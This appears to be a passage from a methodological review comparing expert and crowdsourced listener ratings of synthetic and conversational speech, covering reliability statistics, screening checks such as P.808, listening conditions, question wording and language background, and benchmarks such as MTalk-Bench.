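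Agreement would probably be lower on ordinary synthetic speech. Natural errors are often subtler than planted ones, and Bamgbose and colleagues favored samples on which the linguists were unanimous when balancing the number of good and bad examples in each dimension. The study had no crowd workers, so it cannot show whether linguists judge intonation better than other people. It does show that linguists' intonation ratings would be an unsteady reference for judging a crowd. No reference work specifies how expressive a sentence should be in the way a dictionary specifies which syllable of "harvest" is stressed.

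### What an expert rating is worth

A developer choosing between experts and a crowd needs an exchange rate, meaning the number of crowd ratings that carry as much information as one expert rating. If $R_E$ and $R_C$ are the reliabilities of a single expert and a single crowd worker, the Spearman-Brown formula gives

$$\frac{n_C}{n_E} = \frac{R_E\,(1-R_C)}{R_C\,(1-R_E)}$$

In the ratings of written text discussed earlier, one expert had a reliability of 0.559 for coherence and one crowd worker 0.493, so it takes about 1.3 crowd ratings to match the reliability of one expert rating. The ITU's minimum of ten expert or twenty non-expert listeners implies a ratio of 2. The Cisco researchers needed about 15 Prolific or 25 MTurk responses per item for stable scores and collected four to six expert votes, which suggests a ratio somewhere between 3 and 6. That range is only a rough guide, because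 they never tested how many expert votes a stable score would need.

Crowd scores are usually cheaper than expert scores. In the *LILAC* codec test, the crowd sessions cost $3.42 for 72 scores, or just under five cents per score. A specialist who earns $60 an hour and gives 120 scores in that time would cost 50 cents per score, about ten times as much, so hiring the specialist is better value only if one expert score is more useful than ten crowd scores. Screening workers raises the cost of crowd scores, but not by enough to close this gap. Perrotin and colleagues paid Prolific workers £10 an hour for MUSHRA sessions that they expected to last half an hour. If they paid everyone who finished, the 60 workers they kept cost about £7.40 each instead of £5.

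The exchange rate between crowd and expert ratings accounts only for random noise, not for errors that the whole crowd shares, such as the bunching of MTurk scores in the Cisco test. In that test, paying a small expert panel to rate some of the same recordings would have helped more than paying for extra workers, because the experts' scores would have revealed the bunching and provided the data to correct it.

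Paying experts is most cost-effective for faults that have a right answer. If we treat alpha as the reliability of a single linguist, averaging the ratings of two linguists is enough to reach a reliability of 0.90 on word stress, while expressiveness would take eleven. Few developers would hire eleven linguists to rate expressiveness, and the average would reliably measure only linguists' opinions. Developers could instead ask the people who will listen to the voice.

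## Attention, listening conditions and the question asked

Developers who want ratings from the people who will listen to a voice usually have to recruit strangers online. Nobody can see whether these listeners hear well, wear headphones, sit in a quiet room or pay attention. Any of these factors can make a crowd's scores differ from an expert panel's, even if the two groups would agree under the same conditions. The ITU's P.808 procedure includes checks for all four. Naderi and Cutler built these checks into a web page that runs inside MTurk, and later versions of their toolkit added more.

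### A P.808 test as the worker meets it

The worker first answers questions about age, language, listening device and any past work on speech quality, then takes a hearing test by typing in three digits spoken over noise. The test works on uncalibrated equipment because turning up the volume raises the noise as much as the digits. P.808 makes this stage a separate job and invites some of those who pass to return to do the ratings. Naderi and Cutler moved it into the first rating task, which made their tests four to five times faster. A worker who fails gets paid for that task but can't take another.

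The next checks test the worker's equipment. In one common headphone check, the worker adds up spoken digits that move between the left and right channels. This catches a single earbud but not a pair of loudspeakers, which also play both channels. Naderi and colleagues added a bandwidth check to their test with seven rating scales. The worker hears five samples, each made of two parts separated by a beep, and decides whether the parts differ in quality. In three samples the second part contains extra noise, which starts at 3.5, 9.5 or 15 kHz and runs up to 22 kHz. Any device should play the noise that starts at 3.5 kHz, but only equipment that covers the full range of hearing plays the noise that starts at 15 kHz. A worker with excellent headphones but poor high-frequency hearing would also miss the 15 kHz noise, and couldn't judge those frequencies in a codec either.

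In the environment test, the worker picks the better recording in each of four pairs. The difference within each pair is small enough for a noisy room or a loudspeaker to hide it. A pass expires after 30 minutes in the first toolkit and after two hours in the seven-scale version, because the room can become noisy later. Repeating the test every half hour instead of with every task cut working time by 40%.

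Training is meant to reduce misunderstanding. Workers set a comfortable volume and rate a few clips ranging from very bad to very good, which shows them the range of quality before their ratings count. In the seven-scale version, the page shows feedback on these practice ratings as workers give them.

The real ratings then begin, usually ten to twelve clips at a time, with two more clips as checks. The gold question is a recording whose quality is obvious, so a rating far from the known answer suggests that the worker is careless or has misread the scale. The trapping question seems like any other clip until a voice interrupts it and tells the worker which answer to select, which catches people who aren't listening at all. When workers rated each clip on seven scales, Naderi and colleagues found that the best gold clips had one severe fault and clearly lacked another, probably because careless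 workers tend to give the same score on every scale.

Noise-suppression tests are more demanding for workers. In the toolkit's version for these tests, Naderi and Cutler make workers play each clip again before rating the speech, the background noise and the overall quality. A single playing saved a lot of time but changed the results significantly. Noise in the worker's room also does more harm in these tests, because it mixes with the background noise that the worker is supposed to judge.

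The toolkit applies separate criteria for paying workers and for using their ratings. It accepts a submission for payment if every clip played to the end and the worker passed the headphone check and answered the trapping question correctly. It uses the ratings only if the worker also passed the environment test, answered the gold question correctly and varied their ratings. A worker in a noisy room can therefore be paid even though their ratings are excluded.

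### What the checks achieve

Naderi and Cutler repeated one test over five days. They split the submissions into those that passed a check and those that failed it, then measured how consistent each group's scores were from day to day.

| Check | ICC, passed | ICC, failed | ICC relative to unprocessed speech, passed | Same, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold question | 0.705 | 0.063 | 0.899 | 0.281 |
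| Environment test | 0.685 | 0.451 | 0.901 | 0.455 |
| All checks | 0.719 | 0.286 | 0.907 | 0.556 |
| Headset detection | 0.588 | 0.605 | 0.825 | 0.818 |

Ratings from submissions that failed the gold question were barely repeatable. Whether a headset was detected made no measurable difference, but the detector was poor. It reads device names from the browser's list of audio devices, which omits many devices without a microphone. It found a headset in only 40% of sessions, so the "failed" group must have included many people wearing headphones.

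None of these gaps shows the effect of the check alone, because people who fail it differ from those who pass in other ways too. A worker in a noisy café, for example, may be in a hurry. The groups also differ in size. The toolkit kept about 89% of submissions, and about 89 people took part each day. Suppose the rejected submissions came from ten people a day and the rest from eighty. With the invented variance of 0.25 for raters' habits used earlier, the average level would drift between days by about 0.16 points for the ten people and 0.06 for the eighty. On systems as close together as these, the difference in group size alone would lower the ICC from 0.72 to a little under 0.5, even if everybody were equally careful. The measured ICC was 0.286, so the rejected ratings probably were worse, but by less than the table suggests.

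Filtering also changes a system's average score by less than the gap between the accepted and rejected groups. If the rejected 11% scored a system half a point too high, removing them would lower its average by only 0.055.

Only eight submissions failed a trapping question across all five runs, too few for any comparison. Naderi and Cutler had included a sample trapping question in the training section, so workers knew to expect them. The questions may affect how people work even when almost everyone passes, which could be tested by giving them to some workers and not others.

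Naderi, Polzehl and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Trapping Questions on the Reliability of Speech Quality Judgments*, tested trapping questions with 179 workers on Crowdee, a German platform whose workers were mostly students. The workers rated 200 clips that already had laboratory scores. The first group got no trapping questions. The second heard a voice say that the Crowdee team wanted people to work conscientiously, then ask them to select a particular answer. The third had to say whether a clip contained animal sounds. The fourth rated the quality of clips with animal sounds as usual, and only at the end of the task had to list every animal they had heard.

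Ratings from the group with the spoken message were closest to the laboratory ratings. Their typical error was 0.375 points, compared with 0.426 for the group with no trapping questions, and their Spearman correlation was 0.909, compared with 0.886. Only two of the group's submissions failed the trapping question, so discarding bad data can't explain the improvement. The researchers suggest that the message showed workers that their answers mattered.

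The evidence for trapping questions is weaker than the published p-value suggests. The confidence intervals of the message group and the laboratory overlapped for 35 of the 50 kinds of degradation, compared with 27 for the group without trapping questions. The published value, 0.023, treats the 27 as a fixed benchmark with no chance variation. Treating both counts as samples gives about 0.10. Workers in every group also differed from the laboratory by about half a point on nine degradations, a kind of difference that attention checks don't remove. They tended to mark down speech with the narrow frequency range of old telephones.

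### Noise, loudspeakers and headphones

Background noise has a much larger effect. *Speech Quality Assessment in Crowdsourcing* (Naderi, Möller and Mittag, 2018) tested 56 Germans with normal hearing, each in one session in a laboratory and one outside it. They rated 80 clips on a smartphone, and the researchers compared the average ratings for 20 degradations with earlier scores from a standard laboratory test. During some of the laboratory sessions, recorded cafeteria or traffic noise played at 63 to 65 dB(A), a measure of sound level weighted for human hearing.

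| Place | Headphones | Spearman | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet laboratory | own | 0.972 | 0.24 |
| Quiet laboratory | studio | 0.964 | 0.25 |
| Laboratory with cafeteria noise | own | 0.738 | 0.70 |
| Laboratory with cafeteria noise | studio | 0.540 | 1.01 |
| Laboratory with traffic noise | own | 0.657 | 0.83 |
| Laboratory with traffic noise | studio | 0.472 | 1.91 |
| Real café | own | 0.765 | 0.62 |
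| Living room | own | 0.903 | 0.42 |
| Place of their choice | own | 0.907 | 0.39 |

In a quiet room, people's own headphones did as well as the studio pair. In noise they did better, because most people had brought in-ear headphones, which block some outside sound, while the studio pair had open backs that let it in. An expert panel's expensive headphones are therefore an advantage only if the panel also listens in a quiet room. The error of 1.91 differs greatly from the neighbouring values and may be a misprint.

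The living room and the free choice of place are the conditions most like ordinary crowd work, and both gave results much closer to those from the quiet laboratory than to those from the noisy one. These figures probably overstate the usual harm, because the researchers chose 12 of the 20 degradations on the grounds that crowd and laboratory scores for them had differed before. The simulated noise was also well above the 50 dB(A) that P.808 allows.

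Naderi and Möller (2020), in *Application of Just-Noticeable Difference in Quality as Environment Suitability Test*, measured the smallest difference in noise that listeners could hear, and compared loudspeakers with headphones. Nineteen people with normal hearing listened to pairs of recordings of the same sentence, one with very faint white noise, 50 dB below the speech, and the other with more noise. They said which sounded better, or that they couldn't tell. The difference in noise level started at 15 dB, shrank by 1 dB after two right answers in a row, and grew by 1 dB after a wrong one. This procedure settles around the difference at which the chance of two right answers in a row is 50%. If $p$ is the chance of one right answer, then $p^2 = 0.5$ and $p \approx 0.71$, so the result is the smallest difference a listener gets right about 71% of the time.

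On average it was 9.9 dB in a quiet room and 11.3 dB with street noise at 50 dB(A). It was 9.3 dB with people's own headphones, 10.1 dB with laboratory headphones and 12.4 dB with a loudspeaker. The two kinds of headphones did not differ significantly. Switching from one's own headphones to a loudspeaker raised it by about 3 dB, twice as much as the street noise did. Crowd workers who ignore the request for headphones will miss faint faults that experts on headphones hear, however attentive the workers are.

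The environment test also comes from this experiment. The full procedure takes about ten minutes, too long for a crowd task, so Naderi and Möller gave MTurk workers four pairs with a fixed difference of 10, 8 or 6 dB. All workers then rated 12 degradations with known laboratory scores, whether or not they had passed. Under the most lenient rule, one right answer out of four at 10 dB, ratings from workers who passed correlated with the laboratory scores at 0.968, and ratings from those who failed at 0.751. Under the strictest, three right out of four at 6 dB, the correlations were 0.980 and 0.920, but 61% of submissions failed, compared with 15% under the lenient rule. The settings in between were less convincing. With three right answers at 8 dB, the two groups' ratings matched the laboratory scores equally well.

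Naderi and Möller recommend the lenient rule because it wastes less money, but it is a weak defence against guessing. A worker who picks at random among the three possible answers has a $1-(2/3)^4$, or 80%, chance of getting at least one of four right, while only 11% of guessers pass under the strictest rule. The lenient rule mainly removes people who honestly report that they hear no difference, so the gold and trapping questions have to catch the rest.

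Room noise can raise some scores and lower others. In the MTurk test, the workers who failed gave higher scores than the laboratory listeners to clips with background noise, presumably because the noise around the workers hid it. They gave much lower scores to clips that were too quiet, but in the 2018 experiment, people in the café overrated quiet clips. Both effects on quiet clips are plausible, since room noise can cover the faults in a recording and can also make the speech hard to follow. A developer therefore can't correct for noisy rooms by subtracting a constant from the crowd's scores.

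### Cheating and weak raters

Some workers don't try to listen. Buchholz and Latorre (2011), in *Crowdsourcing preference tests, and how to detect cheating*, reviewed 127 crowd tests in which listeners chose between synthetic voices. At least one kind of cheating became more common over time when nobody checked for it, and excluding the cheaters improved the results. A pilot without cheating therefore doesn't show that later tests on the same platform will be free of it.

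*SOMOS* (Maniati, Vioni and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers screened 987 MTurk workers. Each page held 20 synthetic clips, a human recording and a clip in which the voice told listeners what score to give. Workers had to play everything and tick a reCAPTCHA box meant to block automated programs. Afterwards, the researchers flagged pages on which the worker missed the instruction, gave the human recording a 1 or 2, gave every clip the same score, or scored the synthetic clips on average no more than 0.1 below the human recording.

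Only 49% of the pages from the United States raised none of the four flags, compared with 66% from Britain and 94% from Canada. Workers missed the spoken instruction on 12.1% of the American pages, 2.8% of the British ones and 0.2% of the Canadian ones. However, most flags came from the last rule, which also flags honest listeners. If a listener hears the human voice as half a point better and single ratings vary by about 0.9 points, as in the invented variances, their one rating of the human clip has about a one-in-three chance of falling in the suspicious range. The rule also assumes that human speech is better, so using it to clean data from a test of whether a system matches human speech would presuppose the answer.

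Despite the flagged pages, the crowd's ranking of systems was surprisingly close to an expert's, because averaging over many ratings made up for much of the carelessness. An experienced American linguist rated about 100 pages. The linguist's system scores were lower on average than the crowd's, but had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with the American workers' scores, 0.88 with the British workers' scores and 0.90 with the scores from all countries combined.

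That holds with two hundred widely varying systems, but with a few similar ones, weak raters can hide the differences altogether. In *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2023) gave the same 200 clips to several panels. The clips came from a human speaker and three text-to-speech systems, FastSpeech 2, Tacotron 2 and VITS, and nine people rated each clip. A "good record" means at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 95%.

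| Raters | FastSpeech 2 | Tacotron 2 | VITS | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTurk, anyone | 3.70 | 3.62 | 3.78 | 3.86 |
| MTurk, good record | 3.70 | 3.61 | 3.74 | 3.74 |
| MTurk, good record, United States | 3.73 | 3.73 | 3.79 | 3.87 |
| MTurk, good record, Britain | 2.64 | 2.87 | 3.17 | 3.71 |
| MTurk, good record, India | 3.58 | 3.62 | 4.10 | 4.15 |
| MTurk, passed a listening test | 3.17 | 3.51 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
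| Prolific, United States | 2.81 | 3.02 | 3.12 | 4.12 |
| University students | 3.08 | 3.18 | 3.46 | 3.76 |

Screening workers with a listening test had a large effect, while requiring a good record had almost none. Chiang and colleagues asked 90 workers with good records to listen to ten pairs, each with a human and a synthetic recording, and choose the more natural one. More than half showed no consistent preference for the human voice. The researchers then admitted only the 29 who had chosen it more than 70% of the time, and this group clearly distinguished all three systems.

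Chiang and colleagues stress that their tests produced at least three different rankings, but the table suggests the panels disagreed less than this implies. FastSpeech 2 beats Tacotron 2 only in the first two rows, where all the scores are close together and the gap is within the margin of error. Every panel that could hear clear differences put VITS first, Tacotron 2 second and FastSpeech 2 last, including students whose first language was Chinese. In these tests, poor screening mostly left panels unable to tell the systems apart, much as MTurk scores bunched at the top in the Cisco codec test. If an expert panel had been compared only with the panels in the first two rows, hearing these differences would have seemed to be a special skill of experts, though ordinary Prolific workers could hear them too.

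Few published tests are described in enough detail for readers to judge this. Chiang and colleagues examined 80 speech synthesis papers from Interspeech 2022. Of these, 62 didn't name the recruitment platform, and 68 didn't explain how workers were chosen or how invalid answers were handled.

### Answers from software

According to Chiang and colleagues, Prolific requires workers to verify a phone number and a government identity document, while MTurk may not require the document. Two studies from late 2026 recruited their English-speaking listeners on Prolific: *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* and *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*. The first study recruited its Japanese listeners on Lancers, a Japanese platform.

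An identity check shows that a person opened the account, but not that the same person did the listening, and software can now fill in web pages on its own. Most P.808 checks would not stop such a program, because they detect poor hearing, bad headphones and inattention, none of which is a problem for software. In the customer-service study's attention checks, an agent told the listener to choose it. Software could follow that instruction using any speech recogniser, and the same study used a speech recogniser to transcribe its actors. A program that read the audio files directly could also find the noisier recording in an environment test more reliably than a person in a quiet room, because room noise would not affect it.

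Neither study reports how many answers came from software, but the customer-service results set a loose upper limit on random clicking. When listeners compared a synthetic voice with a human actor and chose the one that sounded more like a real person, they picked the actor 81% of the time. Random clicking would pick the actor half the time, so it could account for at most 38% of the answers, and only if every genuine listener always chose the actor. A program that relied on one of the usual automatic naturalness scores would have lowered the actors' share more than random clicking, because all three scores that the study tried rated the actors below every synthetic system. An agent that imitated typical human choices would be undetectable in these figures.

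Audio tests therefore seem to need different checks, such as repeating clips to see whether a rater is consistent, or using a small group of listeners whom the researchers have met. One of the less obvious advantages of experts is that the researchers know them, which is separate from how well they listen.

### When the wording changes the answer

Two panels can also differ because they answered different questions. Chiang and colleagues ran their test four more times on Prolific, with Americans whose first language was English, keeping the same clips but changing the instructions.

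| Instruction | FastSpeech 2 | Tacotron 2 | VITS | Human | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How natural, with bare labels from poor to excellent | 3.11 | 3.16 | 3.40 | 4.28 | 32 |
| How natural, with each label explained | 3.06 | 3.23 | 3.14 | 3.96 | 43 |
| How distorted | 3.00 | 3.20 | 3.98 | 4.57 | 52 |
| How natural, considering fluency, prosody, intonation, distortion and noise | 2.96 | 3.10 | 2.95 | 3.89 | 52 |

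VITS ranks first, second, first and last among the three systems across the four wordings. Part of this variation is chance, since only nine people answered each version. Chiang and colleagues had already used the second wording on Prolific in their comparison of platforms. Between those two nearly identical tests, the score of FastSpeech 2 rose from 2.81 to 3.06, and VITS went from 0.10 ahead of Tacotron 2 to 0.09 behind it. The published margins of error, about 0.1, don't account for the rating habits of nine individuals, so a change of raters alone could produce the small reversals in the table.

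VITS beat Tacotron 2 by 0.78 points on distortion but trailed it by 0.09 on naturalness, a far larger difference than the one between the two near-repeats. VITS apparently has clean sound but not especially natural delivery. The same kind of listener rated both qualities in this experiment. If a company's audio engineers rated VITS for distortion and a crowd rated it for naturalness, the engineers would score it 0.84 points higher, and a reader who saw only the labels "expert" and "crowd" would mistake the gap for a difference in expertise.

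Asking listeners afterwards what they considered doesn't always reveal that the instructions affected their ratings. Those given the bare wording said they had considered fluency, pronunciation, robotic sound and noise, nearly the same list that the longest instruction gave. Yet their scores ranked VITS first, while the scores from listeners given the longest instruction ranked it last.

The customer-service study, in which one group judged human-likeness and the other preference, shows the same effect with far more listeners. In the first of its two experiments, 455 listeners compared six commercial text-to-speech systems, each with eight voices. A statistical model estimated each system's chance of beating an average system. Rime's chance was 68% on human-likeness and 49% on preference, and Deepgram's was 55% and 40%. Google's was higher on preference, at 49% compared with 33% on human-likeness.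 A test in the paper rejects the explanation that both groups ranked the systems the same way and one was simply more decisive.

In the second experiment, each system competed with the actor's own recording. On average, listeners chose the system 19% of the time when asked which voice sounded human, but 36% of the time when asked which they would rather talk to. On the second question, they chose Cartesia, the most popular system, 49% of the time. Listeners favoured faster speech and fewer pauses between clauses on both questions, but only those who judged preference favoured more variation in pitch. A company that asks linguists which voice sounds most human and customers which they would like to talk to should therefore expect different rankings, even if both groups hear speech the same way.

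The choice of voice can cause the same confusion. The spread among one system's eight voices was about three quarters as large as the spread among the systems. If a crowd heard one voice from each system and an expert panel heard another, they could disagree about a system simply because the voices differed.

### Native and non-native listeners

Language background affects how listeners understand a question. In the foreign-accent study, 160 native English speakers and 160 native Japanese speakers rated English sentences on a five-point scale, each answering one of four questions. Some clips were real recordings of Japanese learners of English, with noise removed by software but no resynthesis. Native English speakers still gave these clips only 2.75 for how natural they sounded.

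Japanese listeners gave the same recordings 3.33, which was 0.58 higher than the English listeners' score. The gap changed with the wording of the question. It widened to 0.76 (2.89 against 3.65) when listeners rated how human-like the speech sounded, and shrank to 0.27 when they rated how natural it sounded as native speech and 0.19 as non-native speech. The authors suggest that English listeners, who hear Japanese accents less often, mistake some of the accent for a fault in the system.

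Of the four wordings, asking about human-likeness showed the differences between synthesis methods most clearly. It also reduced the penalty for a strong accent but didn't remove it. The study recommends raters who know the accent well and suggests that a general crowd is probably not enough for speech like this. Familiarity with an accent is a kind of expertise that audio training doesn't provide, so a Japanese teacher of English might judge this speech better than a codec engineer, and so might any Japanese crowd worker.

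Accent isn't an issue when listeners rate noise and distortion, but their native language still has a small effect. Naderi, Mittag and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Language Proficiency on Subjective Evaluation of Noise Suppression Algorithms*, had Americans on MTurk and Germans on Clickworker rate English, German and Mandarin recordings that had the same twelve mixtures of noise and distortion. Each group's ratings of its own language correlated with its ratings of the other languages at 0.97 or higher. Ratings of the background noise didn't depend on the listener's native language.

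Native listeners usually rated the speech itself higher than non-native listeners did, except for some heavily distorted clips, which they rated lower, perhaps because they noticed when they had missed words. The German listeners' ratings also led to slightly different conclusions about which of the 12 conditions differed, depending on the language of the recordings. On the speech scale, their conclusions for the English recordings differed from those for the German ones on 8 of the 66 pairs of conditions, and those for the Mandarin recordings differed on 5. Some of these changes may come from the recordings rather than the listeners, since each language had different speakers and sentences, and the researchers didn't test anyone's command of English. Specialists who rate a product in their second language might still score its speech a little lower than a native crowd does, whatever their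 training.

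## Evaluations of conversational speech models that draw on two groups of raters

In a codec test, a listener hears a few seconds of speech and judges how it sounds. A listener judging a voice assistant's reply must also consider whether the answer is right, whether the tone suits the caller's mood, and whether the assistant detected background sounds such as a smoke alarm. Two people who hear the same things can still prefer different replies if one cares more about the answer and the other about the tone.

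When raters give only one overall verdict, the words seem to matter most. In *Hearing Between the Lines*, Chandra, Miller and colleagues (2026) had a language model predict human preferences between spoken replies in two public datasets, SpeakBench and S2S-Arena. On SpeakBench, the model was right 59.8% of the time from transcripts and 51.4% from audio. On S2S-Arena, it was right about 79% of the time from either. The researchers concluded that the raters gave too much weight to content. The model may also just be poor at judging audio, but if tone of voice had decided many of the human choices on S2S-Arena, transcripts should not have been enough to predict about four in five of them.

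### Students and MTurk workers in MTalk-Bench

In MTalk-Bench, Du and colleagues had each rater judge one dimension at a time: semantic (what the reply says), paralinguistic (what the voice itself conveys, such as emotion and emphasis) or ambient (how the reply deals with background sound). The replies came from speech models available in May 2025 and, as a baseline, from human speakers.

Du and colleagues used raters from a university and from MTurk. The university raters were undergraduates recruited through mailing lists. They had to submit a listening score of at least 6.5 on IELTS or 25 on TOEFL, received training with worked examples, and earned 1.5 to 2 yuan per valid item. The MTurk raters held the platform's Masters qualification, had an approval rate above 65%, lived in one of six English-speaking countries, and earned $0.40 to $0.50 per group of items. Both groups saw the same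 instructions, interface and tasks. Du and colleagues chose neither group for expertise in speech, so their study compares two kinds of non-expert who differ in training, pay and probably first language.

After filtering, the researchers kept 1,602 of 1,912 arena comparisons and 1,599 of 2,160 rubric assessments, discarding 16% and 26% respectively. The interface stopped raters from moving on before the audio could have finished. A script then flagged answers that contradicted the instructions or relied on an irrelevant quality, such as citing a natural accent when the task was about something else. Finally, reviewers removed spam and copied explanations. The script removes careless raters, but also attentive ones who weigh the reply differently from the researchers, so some of the agreement between the two groups after filtering may come from the filter.

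Du and colleagues conclude that the two groups' rankings "remain correlated", with small differences on paralinguistic and ambient judgements and consistent results at the top and bottom. They suggest attention span, listening conditions and familiarity with the subject as likely causes of the differences. They publish each group's scores separately, so readers can check these statements.

### Where the two groups agree

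Each group's overall Elo rating is the average of its ratings on the three dimensions. The table gives ten of the entries.

| Entry | Students | Comparisons | MTurk | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-Audio-Chat | 1024 | 88 | 1033 | 107 |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 1020 | 121 | 1020 | 118 |
| Human speakers | 1017 | 222 | 982 | 136 |
| Doubao | 1009 | 105 | 1031 | 111 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 1009 | 129 | 1026 | 110 |
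| GLM-4-Voice | 994 | 205 | 1006 | 111 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 991 | 188 | 991 | 99 |
| Moshi | 986 | 69 | 969 | 108 |
| Kimi-Audio | 984 | 65 | 985 | 81 |
| AnyGPT | 975 | 79 | 957 | 106 |

Du and colleagues report that both groups ranked Step-Audio-Chat first and AnyGPT last. Spearman correlations between the two groups' ratings, calculated from the published figures, are high for the models but lower when the human speakers are included.

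| Dimension | Models only | With human speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Paralinguistic | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Ambient | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Average of the three | 0.93 | 0.73 |

For the models alone, the groups agreed best on ambient sound, one of the two dimensions on which Du and colleagues saw differences. But each correlation covers only eight to ten models, and the approximate 95% interval for each dimension runs from about 0.3 to 0.95, so these data cannot show that the groups agree better on one dimension than on another.

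The individual win rates are noisy too. If each group compares a model with others 50 times, each group's win rate has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/50}$, or about 7 percentage points, and the difference between the two rates has a standard error of 10 points. Chance alone typically produces a gap of about 10 points, such as a win rate of 55% among students and 45% among MTurk workers. In MTalk-Bench, each group compared a typical model fewer than 50 times per dimension, so a real difference of 15 points between the groups would usually go undetected.

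With $K = 4$, a win against an equal opponent adds only two points to a model's Elo rating, so the rating takes hundreds of comparisons to settle. The students compared Step-Audio-Chat with other models on ambient sound only four times, and its rating was 1008, which a model gets for winning all four. It ranks below models that won less consistently but had ten times as many comparisons.

Chance also limits how well the two groups' ratings could correlate. Between well-matched models, each comparison moves a rating about two points up or down, so $n$ comparisons decided at random would typically move it by $2\sqrt{n}$ points. By this estimate, chance accounts for about 18% of the variance in the students' average ratings of the nine models and 6% in the workers'. The ratings of two groups with identical opinions should then correlate at about $\sqrt{0.82 \times 0.94}$, or 0.88. The actual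 Pearson correlation is 0.92, so as far as these data can show, students and MTurk workers hold the same opinion of the models.

### Where they part over human speech

Students ranked the human speakers third of ten, while MTurk workers ranked them eighth. The gap of 35 Elo points is nearly three times the standard error of about 13 from the coin-toss estimate, so chance is an unlikely explanation, even allowing for this being the largest of ten gaps.

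The students and the workers disagree most about the voice itself. Each win above expectation adds four Elo points. The students' paralinguistic rating of the human speakers was 1014 after 98 comparisons, which is 3.5 more wins than expected, or a win rate of about 54% if the opponents were evenly matched. The workers' rating was 963 after 52 comparisons, which by the same calculation implies that they preferred the human reply about a third of the time.

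The choice of raters affects one of the paper's main findings, that models beat the human baseline on semantic information. Only two of the nine models in the table had a higher semantic rating than the human speakers among the students, compared with seven among the MTurk workers. In the main results, which combine the groups, the human speakers have an overall rating of 1006 and rank fifth of eleven. The students supplied about 60% of the comparisons involving human speakers, and a different mix of raters would have moved the human baseline up or down the ranking. In a mixed-effects model, this would be a system-by-source interaction, concentrated in the human speakers.

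Du and colleagues measured none of the three causes they propose, and inattention among MTurk workers fits the results poorly. Raters who click at random push every win rate towards 50% and every Elo rating towards 1000. The Elo ratings from the workers ranged from 957 to 1033, and those from the students from 975 to 1024, although the workers made slightly fewer comparisons per model. The workers' wider range suggests that if either group was choosing more randomly, it was probably the students.

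Language is a more plausible cause. The workers lived in English-speaking countries, while the students had to prove their English with a test score. The two groups could judge a hesitation or an unusual accent in a human reply differently, much as Japanese and English listeners in the foreign-accent study scored the same Japanese-accented recordings differently. Reply length could also matter. Across both groups, raters chose the longer of two replies 56.5% of the time, so if the human speakers were brief, a group that valued length more would have rated them lower. Testing these explanations would require analysing the raters' choices by first language and reply length.

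### Yes-or-no criteria did not close the gap

Although a rubric defined quality for the raters, the two groups in MTalk-Bench still gave different scores. The model names in the published table appear to be shuffled. For example, the row labelled AnyGPT, the weakest model in the main results, contains scores that match GPT-4o Realtime's. The two groups' scores in each row still seem to belong to the same entry, because their average usually matches one entry's combined score in the main results.

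Across ten complete rows, the students scored higher than the MTurk workers in nine, by an average of about 10 points out of 100. The students' average was 71 against the workers' 65 on semantic criteria, 58 against 49 on ambient criteria, and 71 against 57 on paralinguistic criteria. This supports the view of Du and colleagues that the groups differ most on sound. However, the 14-point paralinguistic gap is larger than the roughly 9 points that separate the first-ranked model from the sixth in the paper's combined rubric scores.

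A constant gap between the two groups would not affect comparisons of pooled scores, since each group supplied about 75 assessments per entry. But the gap varied from workers scoring 3 points higher to students scoring 29 points higher, and the rank correlation between the groups across the ten rows was 0.69. The gap was widest for a row that matches AnyGPT, which students scored 46 and workers 17. Matching the remaining rows by elimination suggests that the human speakers received 73 from the students and 54 from the workers, which would repeat the arena result.

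Du and colleagues also report that people agreed with each other less on rubrics than on arena choices. To judge the criterion "the model adapts its behavior based on the identified paralinguistic features", a rater has to decide what the features were, whether the model identified them and whether its behaviour changed, so this yes-or-no criterion is not much easier to judge than a five-point scale.

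### How far two listeners agree on each part of a reply

Chandra and colleagues relabelled 497 pairs of replies from SpeakBench and 314 from S2S-Arena, judging content, voice quality and paralinguistics separately before giving an overall verdict. Each label was one of four: the first reply is better, the second is better, both are good, or both are bad. A rater independently relabelled a random part of each collection. The raters are called experts in the main text, but according to the appendix they were two students who were native English speakers.

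The table gives the share of pairs on which the labels matched. Cohen's kappa is estimated from the published label counts, assuming that both raters used the labels equally often and that winners were split evenly between the two positions.

| Dimension | SpeakBench: match | Kappa | S2S-Arena: match | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 76% | 0.68 | 73% | 0.64 |
| Voice quality | 60% | 0.46 | 48% | 0.19 |
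| Paralinguistics | 82% | 0.53 | 75% | 0.60 |
| Overall | 60% | 0.42 | 75% | 0.58 |

After correcting for chance agreement, raters agree most on content and least on voice quality in both collections, although voice quality is the dimension closest to what traditional listening tests measure. Most modern systems sound clean, and two raters can easily differ on whether a slight difference is enough to prefer one response. Raw agreement is highest on paralinguistics, but in SpeakBench 77% of pairs were labeled "both bad" on that dimension, so two raters who used that label at that rate would agree on about 61% of pairs by chance.

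The percentages also come from few pairs. They are consistent with subsets of 50 pairs from SpeakBench and 60 from S2S-Arena, and with samples that small, the margin of error on a 60% match rate would be about 14 points either way.

Most of the disagreement was about when to call a tie. Chandra and colleagues compared the original SpeakBench labels with new overall verdicts that raters gave before rating individual dimensions. The two sets matched on 67% of 496 pairs when ties counted, and on 93% of the 237 pairs where both named a winner. An arena without a tie option, like the one in MTalk-Bench, makes raters pick a winner even when neither reply seems clearly better. Two groups of raters could then agree on every clear case and still produce rather different win rates for models of similar quality.

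### Experts who correct a crowd

Another way to use two groups is to have experts check the crowd's work. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a Turing test for speech in which 397 people playing an online game listened to conversations and guessed whether one of the speakers was a person or a machine. To find out how listeners recognized the machines, the researchers had crowd workers rate the conversations from 1 to 5 on 18 dimensions, including rhythm, stress, emotional expression and memory of what was said earlier. Experts then reviewed and refined the ratings. In the refined ratings, the systems scored close to people on logic and memory but well below them on prosody and emotion.

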